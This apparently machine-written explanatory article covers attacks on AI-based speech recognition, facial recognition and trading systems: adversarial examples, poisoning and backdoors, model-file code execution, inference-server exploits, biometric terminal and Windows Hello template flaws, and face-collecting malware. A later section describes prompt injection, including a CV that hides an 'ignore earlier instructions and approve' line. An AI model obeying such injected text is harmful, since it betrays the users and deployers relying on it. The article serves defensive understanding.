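# Security vulnerabilities of AI systems: speech recognition, facial recognition and automated trading

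## How do these systems work, and where can they be attacked?

Speech recognition, facial recognition and automated trading all rely on machine learning, in which engineers fit a program's behaviour to examples instead of writing rules for it. A speech recogniser turns recorded sound into text. Facial recognition compares pictures of faces to confirm that someone is who they claim to be or to find them in a database. Automated trading programs read market prices and place orders to buy or sell, usually without a person approving each order.

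People attack such systems in two ways. An intruder can break in as they would with any other computer, through a stolen password, a flaw in the code or malicious software. Or an attacker can leave the computer alone and supply an input that makes the learned component, the part whose behaviour came from data, go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in March, notes that many AI systems are open to both kinds of attack, but covers only attacks on learning. A system's owner has to worry about both, and following a single input through the system shows why.

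### From sound to command

A microphone turns changes in air pressure into a voltage, and a converter measures that voltage thousands of times a second (16,000 is a common rate for speech). Software cuts the resulting row of numbers into overlapping slices a few hundredths of a second long and works out how much energy each slice holds at low, middle and high pitches. A neural network takes the sequence of these energy values, called sound features, and gives probabilities for letters or pieces of words. A search procedure then assembles the most probable string, which is the transcript. In a voice assistant, another program matches the transcript to a command, such as "unlock the front door", and sends it to the lock. Some newer designs merge several of these stages into one network.

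The usual measure of speech recognition quality is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. If a speaker says ten words and the transcript has one wrong and one missing, the rate is 20%. The rate is an average over ordinary speech, so it is little help in predicting how a system will handle a sound designed to cause an error.

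Speech recognition identifies what someone said, while speaker verification checks who said it by comparing the recording with a stored sample of the person's voice. A device may run both on the same recording, and one can fail while the other works. A speech recogniser that transcribes a stranger's command correctly will pass it on just as it would the owner's, unless something else checks the speaker. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), which set sign-in rules for US federal agencies, forbid using voice comparison to authenticate people but allow face comparison under certain conditions.

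### From face to open door

A facial recognition system first uses a detector to find the face in the camera's picture and draw a box around it. In the next step, alignment, software locates the eyes, nose, mouth and jaw, then rotates and scales the picture so that they fall in standard places. Kilany and Mahfouz (2026), in *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks and defense*, report that alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a well-known face model, from 98.87% to 99.63%, which removes about two thirds of its errors.

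A neural network then turns the aligned picture into an embedding, a list of numbers, often several hundred long. The network is trained to produce similar lists for pictures of the same person and dissimilar lists for pictures of different people. When a user enrols, the system stores an embedding as that person's template. At the door, it computes a new embedding and scores its similarity to the template. If the score exceeds a threshold, the door opens.

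A score has meaning only within its own algorithm, where it depends on how often photographs of different people score that high. In *Face Recognition* (2026), Patrick Grother of NIST describes running two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several products. One recent algorithm gave a score of 6803.72 and another gave 0.4118, and both counted as strong matches. A 2014 algorithm gave 2521 and failed to match the photographs.

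Everything so far describes one-to-one verification, used in phones and at passport gates, where a person claims an identity and the system checks that claim. One-to-many search takes a face with no claimed identity and compares it with everyone in a gallery. The operator may ask for a fixed number of candidates, such as the best eight, and leave the choice to a human reviewer. Alternatively, the operator may ask only for candidates above a threshold, so the list may be empty. The same algorithm can do both verification and search, but its errors add up very differently in each.

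### Thresholds and the false match rate

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that the system rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate, so the system's owner has to choose which error to reduce. Owners usually favour a low false match rate, because a rejected user can try again.

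NIST requires a false match rate of one in 10,000 or better for sign-in and recommends a false non-match rate below 5%. Good algorithms do much better. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* reports on NIST's running test of one-to-one algorithms, where the default setting is one false match per million comparisons. At that setting, a product slightly above the middle of a field of more than 350 rejected only 1.08% of genuine pairs of border photographs. *Biometric Template Security* (Jain, Nandakumar and Nagar, 2008) reports that the best face systems of 2006 had a false reject rate of 0.8% to 1.6% at one false acceptance per thousand. The two tests used different photographs, so the comparison is rough, but an ordinary product now wrongly rejects about the same share of genuine pairs at a setting a thousand times stricter.

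One in a million sounds safe, and for a phone that compares each face with one template it mostly is. A search is another matter. The chance that one stranger in the gallery does *not* match is 1 − FMR, where FMR is the false match rate. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of N strangers matches is that number multiplied by itself N times. The chance of at least one false match is therefore

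1 − (1 − FMR)^N

With a rate of one in a million and a million enrolled strangers, (0.999999)^1,000,000 comes to about 0.37. So a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns at least one false match about 63% of the time. (In about 26% of searches it returns two or more.)

For small galleries, the chance that a search returns a false match is roughly the gallery size times the false match rate (N × FMR), as long as the product is far below one. Grother applies this to a casino that keeps a list of 500 known cheats and sets its algorithm to a false match rate of one in a million. Each visitor then has a one in 2,000 chance of being falsely matched to someone on the list. If 10,000 people visit each day, staff should expect five false alarms a day even without an attack.

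The formula does not fit every search algorithm. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* reports that a significant minority do not work as a series of separate comparisons. Some of these keep the false alarm rate roughly constant as the gallery grows, and only testing the whole search shows how they behave.

The false match rate also varies between groups of people. Grother reports results for one algorithm on men aged 20 to 35, at a single threshold with a nominal rate of three in 100,000. Pairs of men born in Poland matched falsely about once in 24,000 comparisons, and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550. Picture quality also affects the rate, and comparison with a tiny image (32 by 24 pixels) can produce a high score between strangers. A threshold that the owner tuned on good photographs of one population may therefore allow considerably more false matches in use than advertised.

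For security, though, the false match rate's biggest limitation is that it leaves out active impersonation. Testers measure it with people who make no effort to look like anyone else, which specialists call zero-effort attempts. NIST gives this as one of its reasons for refusing to accept a biometric match on its own. Odds of a million to one don't apply to somebody who holds up a photograph of the owner, and the false match rate can't be used to calculate their actual chance of success.

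### From price feed to order

A trading program takes its input from a market data feed, a stream of messages in which an exchange reports trades and offers. The program uses these to keep a current record of offers to buy and sell at each price, and to calculate features such as recent price changes or the balance between buyers and sellers. The alpha model uses the features to forecast price movements. The program then applies execution rules to determine whether to act on the forecast, how much to trade, at what price and across how many orders. For example, if the forecast is a rise of 0.05% over the next minute and a trade costs 0.02%, the program may send an order to buy 1,000 shares, provided that the firm's position stays within its limits.

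A trading program places no order when its forecast is below the cost of trading, so that cost acts somewhat like the match threshold in facial recognition. However, the program has no enrolled person or template, and its input is open to the public. Anyone with a brokerage account can place an order, which then becomes part of the data that other people's programs read. By contrast, a stranger needs access to a phone to put something in front of its camera.

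### Where an attacker can get in

The three paths have so much in common that one map of attack points can cover them all. Jain and colleagues drew on earlier work that marked eight points of attack in a biometric system, from presenting a fake face or finger to the sensor to overriding the final yes-or-no decision. Adapting that map to all three paths means merging several of the eight points and adding a row for training data, which the older map left out.

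| Point of attack | Speech | Face | Trading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor or source | Sound played near the microphone | Photo or mask in front of the camera | Misleading orders in the public market |
| Channel | Audio file in place of the live signal | False video in place of the live signal | Altered or delayed price messages |
| Software | Flaw in the assistant's app | Tampered matching program | Break-in on the trading server |
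| Model | Sound that yields a chosen transcript | Pattern that shifts the embedding | Price pattern that yields a wrong forecast |
| Training data | Mislabelled recordings | Pictures with a hidden trigger | Doctored price history |
| Stored records | Voice templates | Face templates | Position records and risk limits |
| Final action | Forged command to the lock | Forged "match" signal | Order under stolen credentials |

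A presentation attack puts a fake in front of a real camera or microphone. Many face systems counter it with liveness detection, which checks that a live person is present. An injection attack bypasses the sensor and feeds false video or audio straight into the software. Encrypting the channel alone does not stop an attacker from recording the encrypted message from a genuine login and sending it again later without decrypting it. Jain and colleagues list time stamps and fresh challenges as the remedy.

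Stored templates need more protection than passwords because people cannot change their faces after a leak. A thief can replay a stolen template to the matching program or build a physical fake from it, and an intruder who can write to the database can replace a stored template with their own.

Software and model are harder to separate than they appear in the table. Jain and colleagues describe a matching program that mishandles one input value and always returns "accept" for it. Real faces almost never produce that value, so normal use would not reveal the fault, but an attacker who knew of it could get in at any time. Their example is a programming error, but a neural network can have the same fault even when its code is correct. At the last row of the table, an attacker who can send the "open" signal to the lock does not need to fool the recognition system.

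### What the attacker wants, knows and can reach

Vassilev and colleagues sort attacks by goal, following the traditional categories of computer security. An attack on integrity makes the system produce wrong outputs that suit the attacker, such as a false match. An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system promptly. One variety sends inputs that take unusually long to process, and the delay could hurt a trading firm as much as a bad forecast would. An attack on confidentiality, which the taxonomy lists under the field's customary term "privacy", extracts information about the training data or the model itself.

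Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including the model's design and training data. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about the system and can only use it as a customer would. Gray-box attacks lie in between; in finance, for example, an attacker may know which features a model uses without having the model. Kilany and Mahfouz doubt that white-box attacks are realistic against face systems, since companies rarely publish their models. Their argument is fair for models built in-house but weaker where a company has built on a public pre-trained model, which an attacker can also download. Vassilev and colleagues defend white-box tests as a measure of the worst case.

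The taxonomy also divides attackers' access into six capabilities. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model, or the source code. An attacker may also have only query access, which allows them to submit inputs and read the answers. The sixth capability is a restriction, since in some attacks the attacker can alter training examples but not their labels.

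Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box attacks, which only need query access to a model, typically fool a classifier in fewer than 1,000 queries. A login screen can allow fewer attempts than that, and NIST caps consecutive failed biometric attempts at 50, or 100 if the system also checks for presentation attacks. An attacker facing such a cap would do better to practise on a substitute model and rely on transferability, the tendency of inputs made to fool one model to fool others.

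With goals, knowledge and access in place, the main types of attack are short to define:

- **Evasion** attacks a finished model through its inputs. The attacker alters an input on purpose so that the model gives a wrong output, and the altered input is an adversarial example. It often looks or sounds normal to a person, for reasons that lie in how models learn.
- **Poisoning** attacks a model through the data it learns from, or, in a broader sense that the taxonomy also uses, through its parameters. One result can be a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger switches on in an otherwise normal model. To plant a backdoor through data and then use it, an attacker needs a hand in both the training data and the later inputs.
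- **Privacy attacks** question a finished model in order to learn about its training data, for instance whether a certain person's record was in it, or to copy the model.
- **Malware** is software that someone puts on a machine without the owner's consent in order to spy, steal or do damage. It need not touch the learned component at all.

Malware can still make the learned component easier to attack. An intruder who copies the model file from a company's server goes from black-box to white-box access, and can then prepare adversarial examples on their own computer with no limit on the number of attempts.

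## Which weaknesses come from learning rather than from ordinary software?

An ordinary software flaw is a difference between what a program should do and what its code does. The face matching program that accepts everyone when one odd value comes up has such a flaw. A programmer can find the line that causes the behaviour, and correcting that line fixes every copy that gets the update.

A learned component can fail without any faulty line of code. Its behaviour depends on thousands or millions of numbers set by training, and the code that multiplies them can be correct while the output is wrong. There is also no full specification to check it against. Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels should count as a picture of one particular woman, which is why engineers turned to examples. Standard training requires only right answers on those examples. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy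 (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, point out that it does not require resistance to altered inputs, so a network that fails on a slightly altered picture may still have met every requirement set for it.

| | Ordinary flaw | Learned flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Code departs from what its designers intended | Training rewarded right answers on examples and left other inputs open |
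| Discovery | Reading the code, or testing until the program fails | Searching for inputs that give a wrong output |
| Repair | A patch to the faulty lines | Retraining, which reduces the errors or moves them |
| Spread | Products that share the code | Often also models that other people built separately |

Most of the evidence for the right-hand column comes from image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture.

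### How tiny changes add up

Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed the extreme complexity of neural networks. Goodfellow and colleagues argued nearly the opposite, that networks are too simple in one respect. Their argument starts from a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the products to get a score:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input value by at most e. To raise the score as far as possible, the attacker adds e wherever the weight is positive and subtracts e wherever it is negative. Every change then pushes the score the same way, and the total shift is

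e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If the average size of a weight is m, the shift is e × m × n. It grows with the input's length, n, even though the limit on each change, e, stays the same.

A colour face crop of 112 by 112 pixels has three values per pixel, or 37,632 values. In this example, brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight has size 0.01 (some positive, some negative), and e is 0.004, about one step on the 256-level scale of ordinary image files. The aligned change shifts the score by 0.004 × 0.01 × 37,632, or about 1.5. If the signs of the change are random instead, most of the contributions cancel. The typical shift grows only with the square root of n, so it is 0.004 × 0.01 × √37,632, or about 0.008.

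The deliberate change is therefore almost 200 times as effective as random noise of the same size. In a model that uses the standard logistic function to convert its score into a probability, the deliberate shift of 1.5 multiplies the odds of a match by about 4.5, while the random shift of 0.008 changes them by less than 1%. A system that has coped with camera noise for years can still fail on a deliberately altered picture that looks cleaner than most.

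The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives a formula for the change that reverses a linear model's decision. In the face example, the absolute values of the weights add up to about 376, so a score of 1 falls to zero when each pixel value moves by 1/376, or 0.0027. Twice that change, a little over one brightness step, turns the score into −1.

*Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) predicts from the linear account that all linear classifiers should have the weakness and that it should get worse as inputs get longer. Goodfellow and colleagues' results fit the first prediction. A simple linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s made 1.6% errors on normal digits and 99% on altered ones that people could still read. If the second also holds, a trading model with 40 input features should be much harder to move this way,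 since the same e and weights shift its score by only 0.0016, although an attacker wouldn't have to keep each change too small to see.

### Searching with the gradient

A deep network has no single list of weights linking pixels to the score, but designers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Near any given input, the gradient can therefore stand in for the weights. The gradient is a list with one number per input value, showing how fast the model's error would grow if that value rose slightly. An attacker keeps the model fixed and uses the gradient to adjust the input, with the same kind of calculation that training uses to adjust the model.

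Goodfellow and colleagues' fast gradient sign method takes a single step, moving each value by e in the direction that increases the error. One network misclassified 89.4% of handwritten digits altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so rejecting low-confidence answers would have caught few of the errors. Stronger searches take many small steps, recalculate the gradient after each one and trim the total change to stay within the limit. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer follows the gradient towards it, for example by increasing the similarity to someone's face template or the probability of a chosen transcript.

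Random testing is a poor substitute for this search. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained networks on digits with random noise added, the networks still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of deliberately altered digits in two versions of the test, about as many as before. An owner who tests a product against hiss or blur therefore learns little about how it would perform under attack.

The gradient only helps attackers find inputs that fool a model, and models without a useful gradient can be fooled too. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, note that earlier researchers had fooled decision trees and nearest-neighbour models, which compare an input with stored examples.

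### One change, many pictures and many models

Calculating a gradient directly requires white-box access, so outsiders depend on transferability, the tendency of inputs that fool one model to fool others. According to the linear account, an altered input can fool a model if the change is large enough and in roughly the right direction. Models trained for the same task tend to learn similar weights, so a direction that works on one often works on another.

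Goodfellow and colleagues tested this by giving two other models inputs made to fool a deep network. When the deep network and a simple linear model were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and a strongly non-linear model were both wrong, the figure was 54.3%. The gap supports the explanation, although the researchers concede that the explanation does not account for every shared mistake.

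A single alteration can also work on many pictures. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) built such alterations by going through 10,000 photographs one at a time. Whenever the current alteration failed to change the network's answer, they added the smallest adjustment that did. To keep the alteration faint, they then trimmed it so that each pixel value changed by at most 10 on a scale of 255. For the six networks they tried, the alterations changed the answer on 78% to 94% of 50,000 other photographs.

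These alterations also worked on networks they weren't made for. One made for a network called VGG-19 fooled each of the five others on at least 53% of photographs, and the lowest rate for any pair of networks was 39%. An attacker can prepare such an alteration once and add it to later inputs, which matters for live sound or video, where there may be no time to search for a new one.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then tried to remove the weakness by retraining. They gave one network five more rounds of training, with universal alterations added to about half the pictures, and searched for a new universal alteration. It fooled the retrained network 76.2% of the time, compared with 93.7% before the retraining, so the weakness was reduced but not fixed as a patch would fix an ordinary software bug. This was a light form of adversarial training. Heavier forms reduce the weakness further but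 do not remove it altogether.

### Do models rely on real patterns?

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposes a rival explanation based on the data, in which photographs contain patterns that predict the right answer well but that a slight change can reverse. People do not notice these "non-robust features", but a model learns them along with visible ones such as ears and tails, because training rewards accuracy from any source. An attack changes the non-robust features and leaves the visible ones intact.

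In their main experiment, they altered each training picture slightly so that an existing model classified it as a randomly chosen class, then relabelled it as that class. To a person, the new labels would look wrong, such as "truck" on a picture of a frog. They trained a new model on only these pictures and tested it on unaltered pictures with their true labels. It classified 63.3% correctly on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where guessing would give 10%. On a reduced version of the larger ImageNet collection, it classified 87.9% correctly. Models trained on the normal data scored 95.3% and 96.6%.

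Traces of the visible features could explain a little of that success. A harder version of the test therefore gave every image from a given class the same wrong label, so that the visible features consistently pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy fell to 43.7% and 64.4%, still far above guessing on CIFAR-10, so the faint alterations must have carried real information about the classes.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since one explains how small changes add up and the other explains why a model relies on the patterns those changes alter. But they suggest different defences. If the linear account is right, less linear models should resist attack. One such model responded to altered digits with very low confidence (1.2% on its mistakes), but it still misclassified 55.4% of the digits, and models of its type cope poorly with ordinary variation. If Ilyas and colleagues are right, removing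 fragile patterns from the training data should help even if the training method stays the same, and attacks should transfer best between models that learn the same fragile patterns. When they tested transfer on five network designs, the designs that learned most from the mislabelled pictures were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

The prediction about cleaner data has less support. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated that experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, using changes of up to 8 on the 255-level scale. A model trained on the cleaned pictures classified only 2.0% of attacked images correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Their analysis suggests that fragile patterns returned during training, because cleaning the pictures does not determine how a new model will process them.

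Crawford and colleagues also tested whether fragile patterns explain every successful attack. They trained four more copies of the attacked model from different random starting points, assuming that copies share real patterns in the data but not each other's quirks. With changes of up to 3 on the 255-level scale, about 40% of the successful attacks barely affected the copies. The researchers call these adversarial bugs, meaning blind spots of one particular model. With changes of up to 8, the share fell to 0.2%.

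Attacks that exploit bugs also tend to fail when the picture is changed. Crawford and colleagues built altered pictures designed not to fool other models, then randomly cropped, flipped, rotated and recoloured them. The attacked model returned to the right answer in about 86% of cases, whereas ordinary altered pictures kept their false label 95% of the time. The experiment used small digital images, but it suggests that bugs are of little use to an attacker who lacks the target model or has to work through a real camera. Such an attacker would do better to exploit the fragile patterns that models share.

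The cause of adversarial examples is still an open question. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) see no consensus and propose a third explanation. They suggest that a network stores more features than it has separate room for, so the features overlap and a small change to one disturbs others. In toy models, changing either the overlap or the resistance to attack changed the other. In a full-sized image network, they report only that training for resistance changed the overlap, which is weaker evidence that overlap is the cause.

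### When data works like code

Like evasion, poisoning and the leakage of training data come from learning, and neither requires a programming mistake. Training data partly determines how a model behaves, as code does in ordinary software, so an attacker who alters the data can change the behavior. A model's outputs can also reveal the data it was trained on.

Large language models, which write text by repeatedly predicting the next piece, add a further problem because they do not reliably separate instructions from data. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text or speech in the data so that the model treats it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that security specialists will choose the wrong defences if they treat prompt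 injection as the same problem as SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. In SQL injection, an attacker types a fragment of a command into a web form, for example in the surname box. A badly written program inserts the fragment into its own command, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command and the typed values separate, so the database never treats a surname as a command.

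A language model has no equivalent separation. It receives the developer's instructions and a stranger's document as one text, and predicts the next piece of text from all of it. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions and approve the application, and the model may follow it. Developers can mark which text is data or train the model to prioritise their own instructions, but both measures only make the attack less likely to succeed. Filters that look for known phrases are weaker still, because an attacker can keep rewording the request.

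David C therefore describes language models as "inherently confusable" and expects that prompt injection may never have a complete cure, though this is an unproven judgement about current designs. The practical advice is to limit what a confused model can do, for instance by giving it no more privileges than whoever wrote the text it is processing. A stranger's voice message could then never make a voice assistant built on a language model unlock the front door, however the model interpreted the message.

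### How institutions draw the line

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US organisation that publishes notices of software vulnerabilities, issued one for this weakness in March 2020. Vulnerability note VU#425163 covers neural network classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a model step by step to reduce its error. CERT/CC calls the problem "a vulnerability in the algorithm", and its examples include false transcripts and mistaken face identifications. The note does not fit well into a system built for product flaws, since it names no vendor and its severity fields are blank.

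CERT/CC knew of no specific practical solution when it last updated the note in June 2020. It recommended adversarial training together with the layers of protection that any software needs. An attacker's success depends heavily on how large a change they can make, so CERT/CC's statement that such models "can always be fooled" needs qualifying. Crawford and colleagues' adversarially trained model withstood 61.6% of attacks when changes could reach 8 on the 255-level scale, but only 1.4% when the limit was 32. The note covers only models trained by gradient descent, but decision trees can fail in a similar way without it.

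Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both kinds of flaw. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 15* page lists errors, inconsistencies and faults separately from cyber-attacks, and puts adversarial examples with the attacks. The article's fifth paragraph, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires resilience against outsiders who exploit "system vulnerabilities" in general. It also requires measures, where appropriate, against "AI specific vulnerabilities", including poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. The list does not name prompt injection, although "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" could be read to include it.

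These duties do not apply yet. According to the *Article 15* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu, they take effect on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act and on 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems under Annex I, which concerns products that other EU safety law already covers.

### Does the distinction survive real attacks?

One could object that the distinction is too blurred to be useful, because most attacks need both kinds of flaw. Vassilev and colleagues lend this some support in their taxonomy, where they note that an attack's impact may depend on weaknesses in the surrounding infrastructure as well as in the model. For example, a thief who steals a model file and uses it to design adversarial examples has exploited both kinds of weakness.

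Even in that case, the two flaws need separate repairs. Better server security would stop the theft, but the thief could still develop attacks on a substitute model and rely on them transferring to the original. Making the model more resistant would reduce the value of the stolen file while leaving the server open to the next intruder.

Some attacks on AI products exploit only ordinary software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, describes a flaw that the firm Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, a browser add-on through which Anthropic's language model acts for the user. The add-on waited for a click before running one of nine built-in tasks, but never checked that the click was genuine. Another add-on could fake the click and have Claude read the user's email. A patch could add the missing check, since the flaw was in the add-on's code and the model had not mistaken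 data for an instruction.

The objection is stronger against the first row of the table, because cause alone does not always separate the two kinds of flaw. Plenty of ordinary software has no full specification, and a voice assistant that unlocks the door for any speaker may be working exactly as its designers planned. SQL injection came from a coding habit common to many websites, and David C dates its peak to around 2010, more than a decade after it was first described.

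The way a weakness can be repaired is a better guide to which kind it is. A parameterised query protects a database from SQL injection through any surname a user enters, but adversarial training does not guarantee that a facial recognition system will handle every possible face correctly. The owner therefore also has to limit what the rest of the system will do based on a single match.

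## How do hackers and malware get in without fooling the model?

A model depends on other parts to open a door or place an order. A program loads the model, a server runs it, a device supplies the pictures or sound, a database holds the templates, and an account carries out the decision. Researchers or criminals have found a way in at each of these points, mostly by methods older than the systems.

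### Files that run code

Many developers start by downloading a model file that somebody else trained. Most of the file consists of numbers, which are harmless to read, but the program that opens it must also rebuild the structure that holds them. PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for neural networks, has traditionally done this with pickle, a storage method that comes with the programming language Python. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding objects, and one permitted step is to call a function by name. Normally that function assembles a table of numbers. But the file's maker can name a different one, such as a function that passes commands to the operating system. The computer will then carry out those commands as soon as someone opens the file, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

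PyTorch's developers added a setting, weights_only, meant to prevent this by restricting loading to simple data such as lists, dictionaries and tables of numbers, as BeyondMachines' *Critical remote code execution flaw reported in PyTorch Framework* explains. Their documentation treated the setting as safe, so careful users had reason to think that they could open a stranger's file. The researcher Ji'an Zhou then showed that a file could run commands even with the setting switched on. Docker Scout's *CVE-2025-32434*, named after the flaw's number in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, reproduces the advisory. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), published in April, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 and lists all versions up to 2.5.1 as affected. Version 2.6.0 fixed it.

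### The server that runs the model

Once loaded, a model often runs on a server that takes inputs from many other programs. NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server is a popular open-source platform for this. In August 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz described in *Breaking NVIDIA Triton* how they had linked several flaws in Triton into an attack that could let a stranger take control of the server without logging in.

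The chain started with an oversized request, which could make Triton return an error message containing the name of a block of memory that its own processes used to communicate. Triton also let customers name a block of memory for their inputs and outputs, to avoid sending large amounts of data over the network, but it did not check that the block belonged to the customer. An attacker could therefore supply the name from the error message and read or change the server's private working data. Wiz did not publish the last steps but judged that they could lead to full control of the server.

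An intruder with that much control over a server that compares faces could copy the model, collect the pictures that customers send in, or change a "no match" result to "match" before the server returns it. The error message and the memory feature each looked minor or useful on its own, which may be why nobody had connected them.

Other researchers found more flaws in the same product that year. Trail of Bits' *Uncovering memory corruption in NVIDIA Triton (as a new hire)* (2025) describes two, each rated 9.8 out of 10, that let a remote attacker crash the service. Automated tools had flagged the suspicious code, but it took manual analysis to show that an attacker could exploit it. Zero Day Initiative's *NVIDIA Triton Inference Server IPC Push Out-Of-Bounds Write Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes another flaw, from the hacking contest Pwn2Own. An attacker could exploit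 it without logging in and, by combining it with other flaws, could gain the highest privileges.

Similar problems continued in 2026 in LiteLLM, a program that companies can run themselves to pass requests to language model providers. In the personal blog post *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, Crosley counts eleven security advisories for it. One was for a flaw that let any logged-in user make the program send out the company's secret keys for those providers.

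### The terminal at the door

Face terminals combine the camera, the matching program and the template database in one wall-mounted box. The security company Kaspersky found 24 vulnerabilities in a terminal made by ZKTeco, a large supplier of such devices, and describes them in *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*. None of them required a mistaken face match.

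Besides faces, the terminal accepted passwords, electronic passes and QR codes, and its QR code reader was vulnerable to SQL injection. When the researchers held up a QR code containing a fragment of SQL, the terminal recognised them as a valid user. The camera worked as intended, and the face model played no part in the decision.

Accounts differ on which users an attacker could impersonate. GCVE's *CVE-2023-3938* (2024) describes the flaw as allowing login as any user in the device's database, while Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal* mentions only the most recent legitimate user. The second description may be closer to what a QR code could do by itself, because the terminal used at most 20 bytes of the code, too few for more elaborate database commands.

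An attacker on the same network could also send the terminal remote commands through a protocol whose password was 0 by default, which meant no password. An administrator could set one, but only as a whole number up to 999,999, few enough possibilities for a program to try them all. Some commands could read or write files anywhere on the device. Every service ran with the highest privileges, so any flaw that let an attacker run code also let them take over the terminal.

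These ordinary flaws can also help someone attack the recogniser. Biometric Update reports that an intruder could combine them to download enrolled users' photographs and show them to the camera in a presentation attack. Kaspersky warns that an intruder could also get past verification by adding a new user to the database.

### Why a changed template defeats a perfect recogniser

A face login is secure only if the face at the camera matches the stored template and the template belongs to the account's owner. The recogniser checks only the match. If an attacker stores a template of his own face under Anna's name and sits down at her laptop, even a recogniser with a false match rate of zero will correctly report a match. Better recognition makes his login more reliable, because the face and the template are both his. Liveness detection will also pass him, because he is alive and present.

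Researchers at the German security firm ERNW carried out this attack on Windows Hello for Business, Microsoft's system for signing in to company networks without a password. The work was part of a project funded by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI). ERNW's *Windows Hello for Business* (2025) traces the weakness to how the system uses a face. Two pictures of a face never produce exactly the same numbers, so the system does not turn the face into a cryptographic key. Instead, a successful match unlocks a key already on the laptop, which signs the user in.

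Windows encrypts the template database, which also contains a checksum that reveals changes. But the biometric service has to open the database before anyone has logged in, so all the information needed to decrypt it is on the laptop. An administrator of the laptop can decrypt the database, edit it, recalculate the checksum and encrypt it again. In ERNW's first demonstration, a local administrator and a user of the company network had both enrolled on one laptop. The researchers swapped the identifiers attached to the two templates, and each face then opened the other person's account.

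At the Black Hat conference in August 2025, the researchers showed that their attack on Windows Hello no longer needed a second enrolled person. One researcher enrolled on a separate laptop, extracted his template and planted it on the target machine, according to TechSpot's *New Faceplant attack exposes serious flaw in Windows Hello at Black Hat*.

Someone who administers one laptop does not automatically have rights on the company's network, but can gain a colleague's by planting a face. It is still fair to rank this attack below one that works for strangers, because an administrator already controls the laptop and could, for example, install software that records what its users type.

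ERNW doubts that a small change could fix the problem. Moving the templates into the laptop's security chip would not help, because Windows would still have to fetch them without any secret from the user, and an attacker could do the same. Deriving a key from the face would help, and researchers have worked on methods for it, but Microsoft would have to rebuild much of the system. The existing protection, Enhanced Sign-in Security, is optional. The BSI published the full 170-page analysis in July 2026 (ERNW, *Windows Hello for Business full report has been released*, 2026). According to ThreatCluster's *German BSI Report Reveals Vulnerabilities in Windows Hello Biometric Security* (2026), the study examined a 2021 edition of Windows 10 and found that attackers could modify enrolment records when Enhanced Sign-in Security was off.

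### Malware that collects faces

Attackers can use malware to collect recordings of a victim's face from the victim's own phone. In February 2024, Group-IB's *Gold Rush is back to APAC* described GoldPickaxe, a Trojan (malware disguised as a useful program) for iPhones and Android phones. It posed as Thai government apps, including one for pensions. It prompted users to record their faces and photograph their identity cards, and it intercepted their text messages, which can contain a bank's one-time codes. It could also route the criminals' internet traffic through the victim's phone.

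The criminals first distributed the app through TestFlight, Apple's platform for trying out unfinished apps. After the app was removed from TestFlight, they persuaded victims to install a device management profile. Companies use these profiles to control staff phones, and this one gave the criminals the same control over victims' phones. Neither method exploited a flaw in the iPhone's software.

Thai banks use face recognition to confirm logins and transactions. Group-IB, a cybersecurity company, believed that the criminals used the face recordings to make fake videos of victims and then logged in from their own phones, but it had not seen documented cases. The Thai police confirmed that criminals were installing banking apps on their own Android phones and using captured face scans to get past the checks. In Vietnam, someone lost more than $40,000 after completing a face scan in a malicious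 app. Group-IB suspected that GoldPickaxe was involved there too, but had no direct evidence.

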